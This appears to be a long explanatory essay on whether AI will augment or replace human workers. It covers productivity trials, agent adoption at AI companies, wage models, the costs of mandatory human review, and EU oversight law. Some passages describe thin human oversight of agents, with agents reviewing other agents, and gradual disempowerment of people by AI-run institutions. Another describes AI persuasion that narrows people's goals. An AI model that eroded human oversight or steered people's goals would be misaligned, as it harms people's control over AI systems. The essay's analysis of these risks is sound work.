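METR repeated the trial with newer tools and reported the results in *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Returning developers now seemed to be about 18% faster with AI and new recruits about 4% faster, but both estimates were consistent with no effect. Many developers now refused to work without AI or held back the tasks where they thought it would help most. METR concluded that the true gain was probably larger than the trial showed.

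The person-alone baseline is disappearing in programming because fewer developers will agree to work without AI in trials. These trials also had no AI-only arm. They tested whether AI helps developers, which is no longer the main question in a field where agents finish many tasks by themselves.

#### From one agent to many

Supervised agents have spread quickly. In a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic reported that users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. The share of coding projects on GitHub that showed signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025.

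Anthropic's own staff have gone furthest in delegating work to agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 interactive agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agent hours had passed human hours only in March, and that engineers' code contributions had grown fivefold in six months.

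Developers' work has changed accordingly, with the share of employees' sessions spent managing agents rising from 10% to 22%. Agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in a session waiting for a person. Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that reading everything engineering and research agents produce in a week would take 424 hours, and a week has only 168. Engineers can't be reading most of it, so they have to supervise through samples, tests and summaries, often from other agents. When Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers a year earlier, some already worried about losing the technical skill they needed to supervise AI well.

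#### How much agents can do alone

METR measures agents by their *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an agent completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

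Models did worse on the tasks in the same report that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models on coding and mathematics partly by checking answers automatically, which is much harder for a question such as which research direction to pursue. But METR found models improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so their weakness at these tasks seems more likely to be temporary than permanent.

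Agents also do worse on real work than METR's tests suggest. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes internal OpenAI data in which agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They did well at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on *inference* (running trained models).

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of how long a task agents can do with 80% reliability. Extrapolating from METR's tests gave 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026. This was 133 times the estimate from OpenAI's internal work, which was therefore about 12 minutes. Naam discusses the objection that the gap may be partly artificial, because some of the tasks OpenAI's researchers set may have been impossible for anyone. Even so, an agent that can often do half a day's work, but is reliable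 only on tasks that take minutes, still needs someone to notice when it fails.

Udinmwen reports that some OpenAI researchers' agents use up to $23,000 of computing a day. A researcher who costs $1 million a year costs about $4,000 per working day, so at that level about 85% of the combined spending goes to AI, which makes the team very lopsided by the budget test. It would still be a team in Kulveit's sense if the researcher's choices make the $23,000 worth spending.

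#### A short centaur phase?

Others share Amodei's view that programming's centaur phase may be "very brief". In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that its agents had reached the level of a research intern, able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028. For now, its staff set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system.

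Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark sounds more hopeful about people with long experience. In The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, he says the company is hiring more of them because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". Junior staff fell from 21% of its technical departments in early 2025 to 14%, and from 27% of technical hires to 9%.

These leaders know about unreleased models, but they also sell agents, and predictions that agents will soon do everything appeal to investors. The outside evidence is mixed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusual access to the company, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main estimate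 is that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the speed-up probably comes from AI doing research.

Whether the phase is "brief" also depends on when it began. It has already lasted five years if it began with the first widely used assistants in 2021, but less than one if it began with agents that can do a day's work. Current evidence supports Amodei on routine coding, which agents already do mostly without people, but not yet on choosing what to build or noticing that an agent has gone wrong.

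### The cash machine and the bank teller

People who expect augmentation to last often cite bank tellers. The United States had about 100,000 cash machines in 1995 and 400,000 in 2010, yet the number of tellers grew from about 500,000 in 1980 to 550,000 in 2010, according to the economist David Autor's *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015). Autor cites James Bessen's finding that the machines let banks run a branch with fewer staff. Tellers per city branch fell by more than a third between 1988 and 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, and banks opened over 40% more of them. Tellers spent less time counting out cash and more time selling loans and credit cards.

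The example of bank tellers and ATMs is weaker than it sounds. New laws let banks open more branches in the same years, so ATMs don't account for all the growth in teller jobs. The number of tellers also grew much more slowly than the American workforce as a whole.

The growth in teller jobs then ended. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 364,000 tellers in 2022, a third fewer than in 2010, and projected a further fall of 15% by 2032. Cash machines had taken over one task inside the branch and made tellers' other tasks more valuable. But as customers started to bank online and on their phones, they had less reason to visit a branch, so demand for those other tasks fell too.

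A coding assistant is like the cash machine because it speeds up one part of a developer's work. An agent that turned a customer's request directly into a working program would be more like the phone. That hasn't happened at Anthropic, where Hochstein notes that the number of engineers per product manager has risen to 17. That ratio should fall if agents no longer need engineers to direct them.

The tellers' history shows that a job can grow for thirty years while its main task is being automated, then decline because of a different technology. There was little sign of the decline in figures from the growth years. Because this history is about employment, it can't show whether a teller and a machine together served customers better than a machine alone.

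### Can anyone choose the outcome?

#### Steering AI towards augmentation

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that whether AI augments or replaces workers depends on what people decide to build. AI that imitates people can replace them, and workers who are easy to replace lose the power to bargain for a share of the gains, while AI that lets people do new things leaves them indispensable. Brynjolfsson thinks researchers, managers and lawmakers all have too much incentive to favor AI that imitates people.

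The essay describes a thought experiment in which inventors in ancient Greece automate every job of their time. The Greeks would have had free pottery, clothes and carts, but no antibiotics or aircraft. Most of the value of later technology came from doing things nobody had done before. This is a good argument that augmentation is worth having, but it doesn't show that people will remain necessary, because an AI might do the new things as well.

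In *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023), Daron Acemoglu, Autor and Simon Johnson argue for AI that creates new tasks for workers and spreads expertise, such as a tool that helps a nurse or an electrician handle problems that now need a specialist. They propose public funding for such tools, a greater say for workers in how employers introduce AI, and more equal taxes on labour and machines. Acemoglu and two other economists had earlier estimated that the US taxed labour at over 25% but equipment and software at about 5%. An employer may therefore automate a job even when a worker would be cheaper before tax.

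Some of the data support the view that augmentation can last. People delegate more in Claude Code than in chat, even with the same model, so designers can influence how work is divided between people and AI. New tasks have also appeared, such as managing agents, which hardly existed as a job three years ago. When AI took over the short texts that one Anthropic team used to write for the company's website, the team moved on to writing prompts and tests for Claude.

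But AI may soon take over the new tasks too. Hochstein describes Anthropic staff building agents to sort the requests that other agents send them, and using one agent to review another's output, so automation of these tasks has already begun. The new tasks also favour people with experience. In interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) found few layoffs but less hiring, which hurts people who don't yet have a job more than those who do.

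The people best placed to choose augmentation may not choose it. In Anthropic's June survey of about 9,700 Claude users, those who delegated the most were also the most optimistic about their pay and job security. They may be wrong, or may just be enthusiastic about AI, but they don't seem to want tools that do less.

*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* proposes that AI developers compete on benchmarks that score a person and an AI together. This could help, because developers work hard to improve whatever the popular benchmarks measure. In Merali's experiment, stronger models did better alone but didn't improve their users' work, and such a benchmark would have shown this. But a customer who can see both the joint score and the AI's own score will buy the AI alone if it scores higher.

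Policy can probably prolong augmentation and determine which jobs keep it longest. The evidence that it could make augmentation permanent is much weaker, because the tax and design changes affect what is profitable to build now but do not limit what AI can eventually do.

#### Competition removes the person

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) distinguishes tool AIs, which only advise a person who then decides what to do, from agent AIs, which act by themselves. It gives two reasons to expect agents to outcompete tools.

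A person in the loop is slow and expensive, so a company that lets its AI act will outcompete one that makes its AI wait for a person. Acting also makes an AI more intelligent, because an agent can choose which data to collect, which calculations to run and which other programs to use, and it learns from the results. So even someone who wants only good advice would end up preferring an agent.

The second argument has held up very well in programming. An assistant that suggests a line of code can't test it. Developers switched to agents largely because an agent can run the program, read the error message and try again.

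The first has held up less completely. Agents that wait for people 80% of the time look like the inefficiency Gwern had in mind, but Hochstein points out that the Anthropic study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A waiting agent costs very little, so the main problem is delay. Delay matters a lot in a race between AI companies, but an insurance customer may not care whether a ruling takes one hour or five. Competition should therefore remove people from fast-moving fields first, and may leave them in place for years in others.

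Competition also favours removing people only where the work doesn't suffer. OpenAI's agents still fail more than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks, and a rival that got rid of its researchers would have to catch those failures some other way. So far, competition has moved people from each step of the work to the points between steps. Gwern's argument implies that they will lose those roles too if reliability keeps improving, and nothing in the data contradicts that.

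#### Slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to take decades. They distinguish advances in AI from the products that use them, and both from the slow process by which organisations adopt those products and rearrange their work. Factories needed about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric power, because replacing steam engines achieved little until owners redesigned their buildings around electric motors.

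The companies Anthropic interviewed said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it, which closely fits this account. Anthropic also found that language models could theoretically do 94% of the tasks in computing and mathematical jobs, but that people used Claude for only about a third of them.

Programming fits the prediction of slow change less well. Coding agents went from a novelty to 20 hours of a user's week in little more than a year. Agents at Anthropic overtook employees' working hours and reached six times that number within five months. An AI company with unlimited access to its own product is a very atypical employer, but the growth on GitHub shows that the change isn't confined to AI companies. Programmers can adopt a tool without asking a regulator, and tests catch many of its mistakes. Hospitals and insurers have neither advantage,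 so the prediction is safer for them.

Narayanan and Kapoor's other prediction, that more and more work will consist of controlling AI, has held up so far. The doubling of time spent managing agents fits it, and Kapoor told *MIT Technology Review* that he wasn't surprised by models' weak results on METR's open-ended tasks. Whether people keep that work depends on whether models continue to lag in judgement, and one set of tests can't show that they will.

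Slow adoption can keep people working with AI even when they no longer improve its results. An insurer may take twenty years to reorganise its claims department because of old software, union agreements and cautious managers. An assessor who is 50 today could therefore work with AI until retirement, even if the AI alone would have made better rulings for most of that time.

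## Would people still be needed if AI were better at everything?

Slow adoption could keep the assessor employed until retirement, but only because the insurer hadn't finished reorganising. There are also arguments that people would still have a role even after every organisation has adapted and AI does every task better than people. These arguments don't require complementarity, because they don't depend on a person improving the AI's answer.

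### Comparative advantage

The economist David Ricardo used comparative advantage in the nineteenth century to explain why a country can gain from trade even if it is worse than its partner at making everything. The gain depends on how much each side gives up by doing one job instead of another.

*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, applies this to AI. Suppose an hour of a human doctor's time produces $200 of value. The computing power an AI would need for the same appointment could produce $1,000 of value in medicine or $2,000 in electrical engineering. Although the AI is five times better than the doctor, using it for the appointment would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering work, so the computing power goes to engineering and the human sees the patient.

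This works only while computing is scarce. Once there is enough for all the most valuable engineering, any extra goes to medicine, and the doctor has to compete with the AI on price.

Suppose a person makes one unit of something in an hour and an AI makes 100. If the AI costs $2 an hour, each of its units costs 2 cents, so nobody will pay the person more than 2 cents an hour. If a shortage of computing power raises the AI's cost to $2,000 an hour, the person can charge up to $20 an hour. The most a person can earn per hour is the AI's hourly cost divided by how many times more productive the AI is.

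| AI's cost per hour | Highest wage if the AI is 100 times as productive | Highest wage if it is 10 times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | $0.02 | $0.20 |
| $200 | $2 | $20 |
| $2,000 | $20 | $200 |

By comparative advantage, people should choose the work where the AI's lead is smallest. The argument implies that people would still have work, but whether it pays enough to live on depends on the price of AI. *On comparative advantage and AGI* likewise argues that no economic law guarantees enough jobs or pay above any given level. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, warns that pay could fall below what a person needs to survive.

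Noahpinion replies that AI's opportunity cost will keep rising, because a richer society will keep finding more valuable things for AI to do. Computing is scarce now. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on the best models. Working around the clock, they would put in as many hours as roughly 140 to 720 million full-time employees, compared with over three billion workers worldwide.

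But Epoch AI also finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, AI work that costs $2,000 today would cost about $154 in a year and $12 in two. The person's highest possible wage would fall from $20 to 12 cents over those two years. The decline will probably slow. The newest models often cost more than older ones, but a worker competes with the cheapest AI that can do the job.

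A wage of 2 cents wouldn't necessarily mean poverty. If AI made everything that cheaply, 2 cents would still buy one unit, as much as the person produced. The danger comes from land and other things AI can't make cheaper, and from energy, which both people and data centres need. Noahpinion accepts that horses were replaced for this kind of reason. Their comparative advantage was in pulling things, but the land and care they needed became more valuable in other uses. The blog now advocates limits on how much land and energy data centres can take, so its hopeful conclusion depends partly on policy.

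Comparative advantage can also fail inside a company. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining tasks, redefining work*, model production as a series of steps and show that it may be better to give AI several steps in a row. For example, if an AI reads an insurance claim and writes the final letter, having a person calculate the payment in between means two handovers. The insurer may give the calculation to the AI too, even if that is the step where the person comes closest to matching the AI.

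### The last tasks left to people

Partial automation can make a worker more valuable. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb model jobs in which the qualities of all the tasks are multiplied together, so one very bad task can ruin the result. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*.

*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, from the newsletter aleximas, explains why automating some tasks can raise pay. A worker with fewer tasks can spend longer on each and do it better. In the model, twice the time gives twice the quality. Suppose the insurance assessor splits the day evenly among four tasks and does each with a quality of 1. The AI then takes over one task after another, also with a quality of 1, and the assessor divides the day among the rest.

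| Tasks the AI does | Quality of each task the assessor still does | Overall result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 2.37 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | – | 1 |

An AI that did the first task only half as well as the assessor would still raise the overall result to about 1.19. To take over the last task without lowering quality, the AI would have to do it four times as well as the assessor originally did, because the assessor now spends all day on it. Real gains would usually be smaller, because an interview that lasts twice as long is rarely twice as good.

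The employer's incentive to automate also grows as fewer tasks remain. Suppose it costs $10 million to automate any one task. If the worker has 19 other tasks, the company still has to pay the worker afterwards, but if only that task is left, the company saves the whole salary. aleximas therefore considers truck drivers, whose job is mostly one task, more at risk than management consultants, who have many. A reader of the post concluded that workers in such jobs will become more and more valuable until they suddenly lose that value.

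#### When the last tasks go

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how automation affects wages across a whole economy. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can. In the model, production needs many kinds of task, and more of one can't easily make up for less of another. Automation raises wages as long as companies invest in machines fast enough to keep human labour scarce. But it also pushes workers into the tasks that remain. If automation outpaces investment, those tasks can't employ everyone, and some people have to compete directly with machines. Wages then collapse, even though some tasks still need people.

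| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | keep rising |
| Baseline AGI | all tasks within 20 years | rise slightly, then collapse before the last task goes |
| Aggressive AGI | all tasks within five years | collapse after about three years |
| Bout of automation | many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | collapse, then start to recover around year nine |

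These simulations illustrate the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts. If AI becomes better at everything and companies automate everything they can, only the two AGI scenarios apply. The outlook is worse when Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, because wages then peak after about ten years even under business as usual.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, examines where an economy ends up if AI can do all work, given enough computing, and computing keeps growing. He calls work a *bottleneck* if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, and suggests food, energy and science as examples. Other work is *supplementary*, which might include crafts, hospitality and academic economics.

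Suppose AI produced the energy and people did all the farming. Energy would keep growing while food stayed the same, so the economy would eventually gain more by moving some computing power from energy to farming. By this reasoning, AI ends up doing some of every kind of bottleneck work, including work where people have a comparative advantage. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human, but only because computing power is worth more elsewhere.

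People's wages in this economy can't exceed the value of the computing needed to replace them, the same ceiling as in the table of AI costs. The amount of computing keeps growing, but the value of one more unit settles at a constant. Wages therefore stop growing with the economy, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. If that is right, Noahpinion's prediction that AI's opportunity cost will rise without limit is wrong, because the total value of AI's work can grow forever without an extra hour of it becoming more valuable.

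Restrepo also shows that total wages would be no lower than before AGI. If they were, workers could do better by setting up a zone without AI and producing what they used to. The result holds only if computing and human skill are the only scarce resources, since the zone would also need land and energy. Even then, some groups of workers could lose while others gain.

This result is compatible with Korinek and Suh's wage collapse, because Restrepo compares against an economy that has no computing. In Korinek and Suh's main model, wages fall to what people could produce without machines, which is a little over a third of the starting wage with the settings they used. People who already depend on machines could therefore see their wages fall a long way even if they were guaranteed at least what they could earn without machines.

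#### Could one bottleneck stay human?

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that human labour remains important if even one essential physical task cannot be automated. That is a good reason to doubt that AGI will arrive soon for physical work, but the result does not apply if AI is better at everything.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues, against Restrepo, that people will be missed because growth will depend on their ability to verify what AI produces. But AI can verify things too. Google DeepMind's fact-checking AI was already more accurate than its human raters, and ordinary computer programs can check mathematical proofs too long for anyone to read. The paper also predicts that people will take on legal liability. This is a stronger point because liability depends on who must answer for a mistake, not on who is best at finding it.

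The last tasks may take a long time to automate. In *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), AI improves by learning from data, and the final stretch is always slow, even when full automation is the eventual outcome. Wages in the model still stagnate in the long run. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) finds that near full automation, the number of jobs and total labour income shrink together, even if pay in the remaining jobs holds up. A few very well-paid people could therefore still be doing essential work after most people had lost their jobs.

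### When customers want a person

The wage ceiling doesn't apply if a customer specifically wants a person, because an AI can't supply that at any price. Chess is the usual example. Chess.com passed 100 million registered members in December 2022, 25 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. People are still interested in human games, and engines now help spectators follow them.

Chess's popularity hasn't raised its top prizes, though. The 2024 world championship match had a prize fund of $2.5 million, compared with $3 million in 1990, when the best players could still beat any computer. After inflation, the fund fell by about two-thirds. Leading players now have other sources of income, such as online events and streaming, but most of those 100 million members are customers who play for fun rather than for a living.

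Human chess isn't an example of complementarity either. A player who consults an engine during a tournament game is cheating, because the audience wants to see what people can do without one.

Customer preference would keep people in a job only if customers still wanted a person when they knew that an AI would do the job better. They clearly would for sport and probably would for live music and religious services, but medicine is much less clear. Restrepo asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked a human touch. He also doubts that people would insist on a human therapist if an AI therapist knew them perfectly and was always available. Some people surely would, but his examples show that a preference for people can weaken when the difference in quality is large and the result matters.

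Jobs in which customers care who does the work are far too few in today's economy to employ everyone. Arts, entertainment and recreation provide under 2% of American payroll jobs. Adding hotels and restaurants raises the share to about 11%, but that is too high, since many diners care more about the food than about who cooks or serves it. Childcare and some teaching might also count.

If AI makes most goods very cheap, people could spend a larger share of their income on things that only other people can provide. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic" for jobs that society chooses to keep human, such as those of priests and judges. They find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even after full automation becomes possible. But this requires customers who want human work and can pay for it. As *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out, people still keep horses, largely for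 entertainment, but far fewer than before the car.

Knowing that a machine could do the job may also make work feel less worthwhile. In *Replaceable but Employed*, Gans (2026) models this loss of meaning and concludes that automation can reduce the value of work before it eliminates any jobs. Chess players seem to have avoided this loss, perhaps because their games never had to produce anything other people needed.

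### Deciding what to want

In *The Boundaries of Automation*, Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026) argue that people could remain necessary even if they had no skill that AI lacked. They accept that complementarity gives people a role now, but don't consider it a decisive reason to expect one in the long term, because AI may learn to make the same contributions or get better results another way.

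Some of their reasons for keeping people involved depend on what people value. A student works through a proof to learn, so having an AI supply it defeats the purpose. A physician may have to authorise a treatment because they are responsible for it. These reasons hold however much AI improves, but only while people still care about learning or responsibility.

Their main argument, which they call *target emergence*, is that in some tasks nobody has fully decided what would count as success until they see some attempts. In their example, someone asks an AI for a picture of a modern coffee shop. The AI draws several, as asked, but seeing them changes the person's standard, and the person realises that they want a warm, quiet neighbourhood café.

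Fourati and colleagues distinguish cases by how much the person's goal changes. Sometimes the person already knew what they wanted but couldn't describe it, and a better AI might guess it. Sometimes a vague aim, such as writing a persuasive paper, becomes more precise. In the strongest cases, the person adopts a new standard, as when a designer who wanted something elegant decides that accessibility matters more.

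Fourati and colleagues argue that even if an AI were good enough to predict the café and draw it straight away, the person might reject the picture because they hadn't yet made the comparisons that would have made it appealing. If the AI persuaded the person with a clever explanation, that explanation would have shaped their goal, so the AI would have compressed the process into one exchange rather than removed it.

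That reply protects the argument by requiring very little participation. If a single persuasive message counts as participation, a person could take part for a few seconds and accept whatever the AI proposed. Fourati and colleagues recognise part of this danger, which they call *target collapse*. An AI may narrow people's choices too early and lead many of them to the same goals. They want people to be able to inspect and reverse an AI's influence. They suggest how researchers could study target emergence, but they haven't tested how often it happens.

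Their argument also makes a stronger case for needing customers than for needing workers. A claimant torn between a repair and a cash payment has to take part in the choice because the claimant's own goal is still forming. The assessor doesn't have to take part, since an AI could show the claimant both options, answer questions and arrange the one they choose. People would then still be needed because they want things, but they aren't usually paid for that.

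### Institutions that no longer need people

People benefit from being the ones whose wishes count only if companies and governments act on those wishes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies and governments do this largely because they need people's work. Pay for labour has made up around 60% of American output for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Most businesses therefore have to please people who earn their money by working.

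Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. According to Kulveit and colleagues, this dependence gave governments reasons to build schools and extend political rights. It also limits what rulers can do, because officials and soldiers may refuse orders. AI could remove these limits without anyone planning a takeover, because companies and states that replace people outcompete those that don't.

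The closest existing parallel is the *rentier state*, whose government is funded by income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would be in a similar position. People might stay comfortable but lose their influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

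The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, are much more optimistic. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse but most people to become much better off, because people also have other sources of income, such as investments. This answers the worry about low wages for anyone who owns enough or receives enough from the state, but it doesn't answer Kulveit and colleagues, who point out that redistribution would make citizens depend on the state just as the state stopped depending on them.

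Governments' need for people's work can't fully explain why they look after them. Many states spend heavily on pensioners, who have stopped working but still vote. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy, though it was one before it found oil. These examples suggest that good institutions can outlast the conditions that helped create them. But pensioners have children who work, and Norway still needs its teachers, police and tax officials. No state has ever governed without human labour, so nobody has seen whether voting rights alone would be enough to make a government look after its people.

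*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios, arguing that they all assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. Progress could be interrupted if most customers lost their income and the economy struggled to pay for ever more data centres, or if voters restricted AI while they still had the power to do so. An interruption would give people time, but it wouldn't remove the incentive to replace them.

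The two papers therefore address different conditions for human relevance. Fourati and colleagues explain why an AI that serves people would have to keep involving them, and Kulveit and colleagues ask why anyone would keep running AI to serve people. An insurance company has a reason to ask what claimants want if they have money and a choice of insurers. Claimants with neither have to rely on the law, and on a government that still has some reason to enforce it.

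## What does mandatory human review cost once the AI outperforms its reviewers?

Laws can also keep people involved through *mandatory review*, which requires a person to check every AI output of a given kind. This makes sense while the AI makes many mistakes that people can catch. Once the AI is more accurate than its reviewers, the rule has four drawbacks. Reviewers add errors of their own, cases wait in a queue, someone has to pay for the reviewers' time, and everyone else may trust the result more than they should.

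### Ten thousand cases a day

Suppose an insurer's AI rules on 10,000 claims a day and gets 99% of them right. A person spends five minutes reviewing each ruling. As in the earlier override example, reviewers correct half of the AI's errors and wrongly overturn 2% of its correct rulings.

| Each day | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors that remain | 100 | 50 |
| Right rulings that reviewers spoil | 0 | 198 |
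| Total wrong rulings | 100 | 248 |
| Accuracy | 99% | 97.5% |
| Reviewers' time | none | 833 hours |

The insurer has to employ about 104 people on eight-hour days, and ends up with two and a half times as many wrong rulings. Review would be expensive even if reviewers never changed a correct ruling to a wrong one. They would spend 833 hours making 50 corrections, or nearly 17 hours per correction, which costs about $670 at $40 an hour. That is cheap for correcting a wrongly refused $50,000 fire claim, but not for a $200 phone claim.

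Delay depends on whether there are enough reviewers. If illness and holidays leave the insurer with 90, they can review 8,640 claims a day, and another 1,360 join the queue. After 20 working days, 27,200 claims are waiting for review, although the AI ruled on each in seconds. That backlog is more than three days' work for the 90 reviewers.

False assurance is harder to measure. If the insurer's managers believe that reviewers catch 95% of errors and introduce none, they will expect five wrong rulings a day when there are 248. They may then cancel the audits that would have revealed the true figure, or give the AI harder claims. A claimant who reads that a person has checked the ruling may decide not to appeal.

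Reviewers with a long queue may start approving rulings at a glance. At ten seconds a claim, four people could get through all 10,000. They would rarely change a ruling, for better or worse, so the added errors, the delay and most of the labour cost would disappear. The false assurance would remain, because every ruling would still carry a person's approval.

### The speed limit

Review also limits how much an AI can speed up the work. Suppose a claim took 50 minutes before the insurer had AI, and review takes five. Even if the AI does everything else instantly, each claim still takes five minutes, so the process can be at most ten times faster.

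If r is the share of the original time that review takes, and the AI does everything else k times faster, the overall speed-up is 1/(r + (1 − r)/k). Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made a similar argument in 1967 about programs with some steps that can't run in parallel.

| How much faster the AI does the rest | Overall speed-up if review is a tenth of the work |
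|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.3 times |
| 100 times | 9.2 times |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 times |
| Instantly | 10 times |

Hiring more reviewers lets the insurer handle more claims, but it doesn't raise the number each person can handle or shorten the minimum wait. The limit changes only if the review time changes. Cutting the review to two and a half minutes would raise the limit to 20 times. So once the AI is fast, easier checking speeds up the work more than a better AI does.

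### Where people are already the bottleneck

#### Code review

Software companies usually have a second developer review each code change before it goes into the product. In 2025, Faros AI, which sells software for tracking developers' work, reported on more than 10,000 developers. Those on teams that used AI heavily completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more code changes, but reviews took 91% longer. The figures are correlational and Faros AI has a commercial interest in them, but they fit what later happened at Anthropic, where agents spend most of a session waiting for a person and produce far more than anyone could read.

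#### Security flaws

Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses its Claude models to search for security flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic publishes a count of what happens to them. These were the figures on 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude reports a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| An outside security firm has reviewed it | 6,376 |
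| The firm has confirmed that it is real | 6,009 |
| The software's maintainers have received a report | 5,087 |
| The maintainers have released a fix | 629 |

The firms rejected only 367 of the findings they reviewed, while more than 31,000 others had not gone through this review. The backlog is growing. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, published on 8 October 2026, reported just over 29,000 candidates, of which the company had reviewed about 6,000. Over the next three and a half weeks, the company added nearly 9,000 candidates but reviewed only a few hundred more.

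The maintainers have a backlog too. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) cites a count by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck, who found that Anthropic's public ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed and listed 4,866 more as reported to maintainers. Anthropic's own total was 629 fixes, still only 12% of the flaws it had reported. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September and recorded just 15 more fixes.

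Review accounts for only part of this second backlog, because maintainers also have to write and test each fix. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reports that a serious flaw takes about two weeks to fix on average, and that some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

Anthropic has tried skipping the outside firms' paid review by sending thousands of unchecked reports straight to maintainers, including those who asked to receive everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic and was left to check them himself. He analysed 34 and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities. The security firms had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but the two results aren't directly comparable, because the firms' findings came from many other projects and the firms also counted real bugs that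 a maintainer would see no reason to fix.

Delay matters here because an attacker with a similar AI may find the same flaw. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the time before the company publishes a flaw's details from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. The shorter deadlines put more pressure on maintainers without giving them more people. The visible harm from delay is small so far. VulnCheck knew of attacks on only two of the 442 published flaws that it credits to Anthropic.

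### What the law requires

#### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or price health insurance. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

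- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override what it produces
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

This list does not require a person to approve each output. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so a person who monitors the system and can stop it may be enough in some cases.

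The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If two reviewers like those in the insurance example made their mistakes independently, the second check would cut the share of false matches that get through from a half to a quarter, but raise the share of true matches rejected from 2% to about 4%. That is a sensible trade if stopping an innocent person is much worse than missing a match.

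Companies don't have to comply yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment delayed them. It took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. According to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

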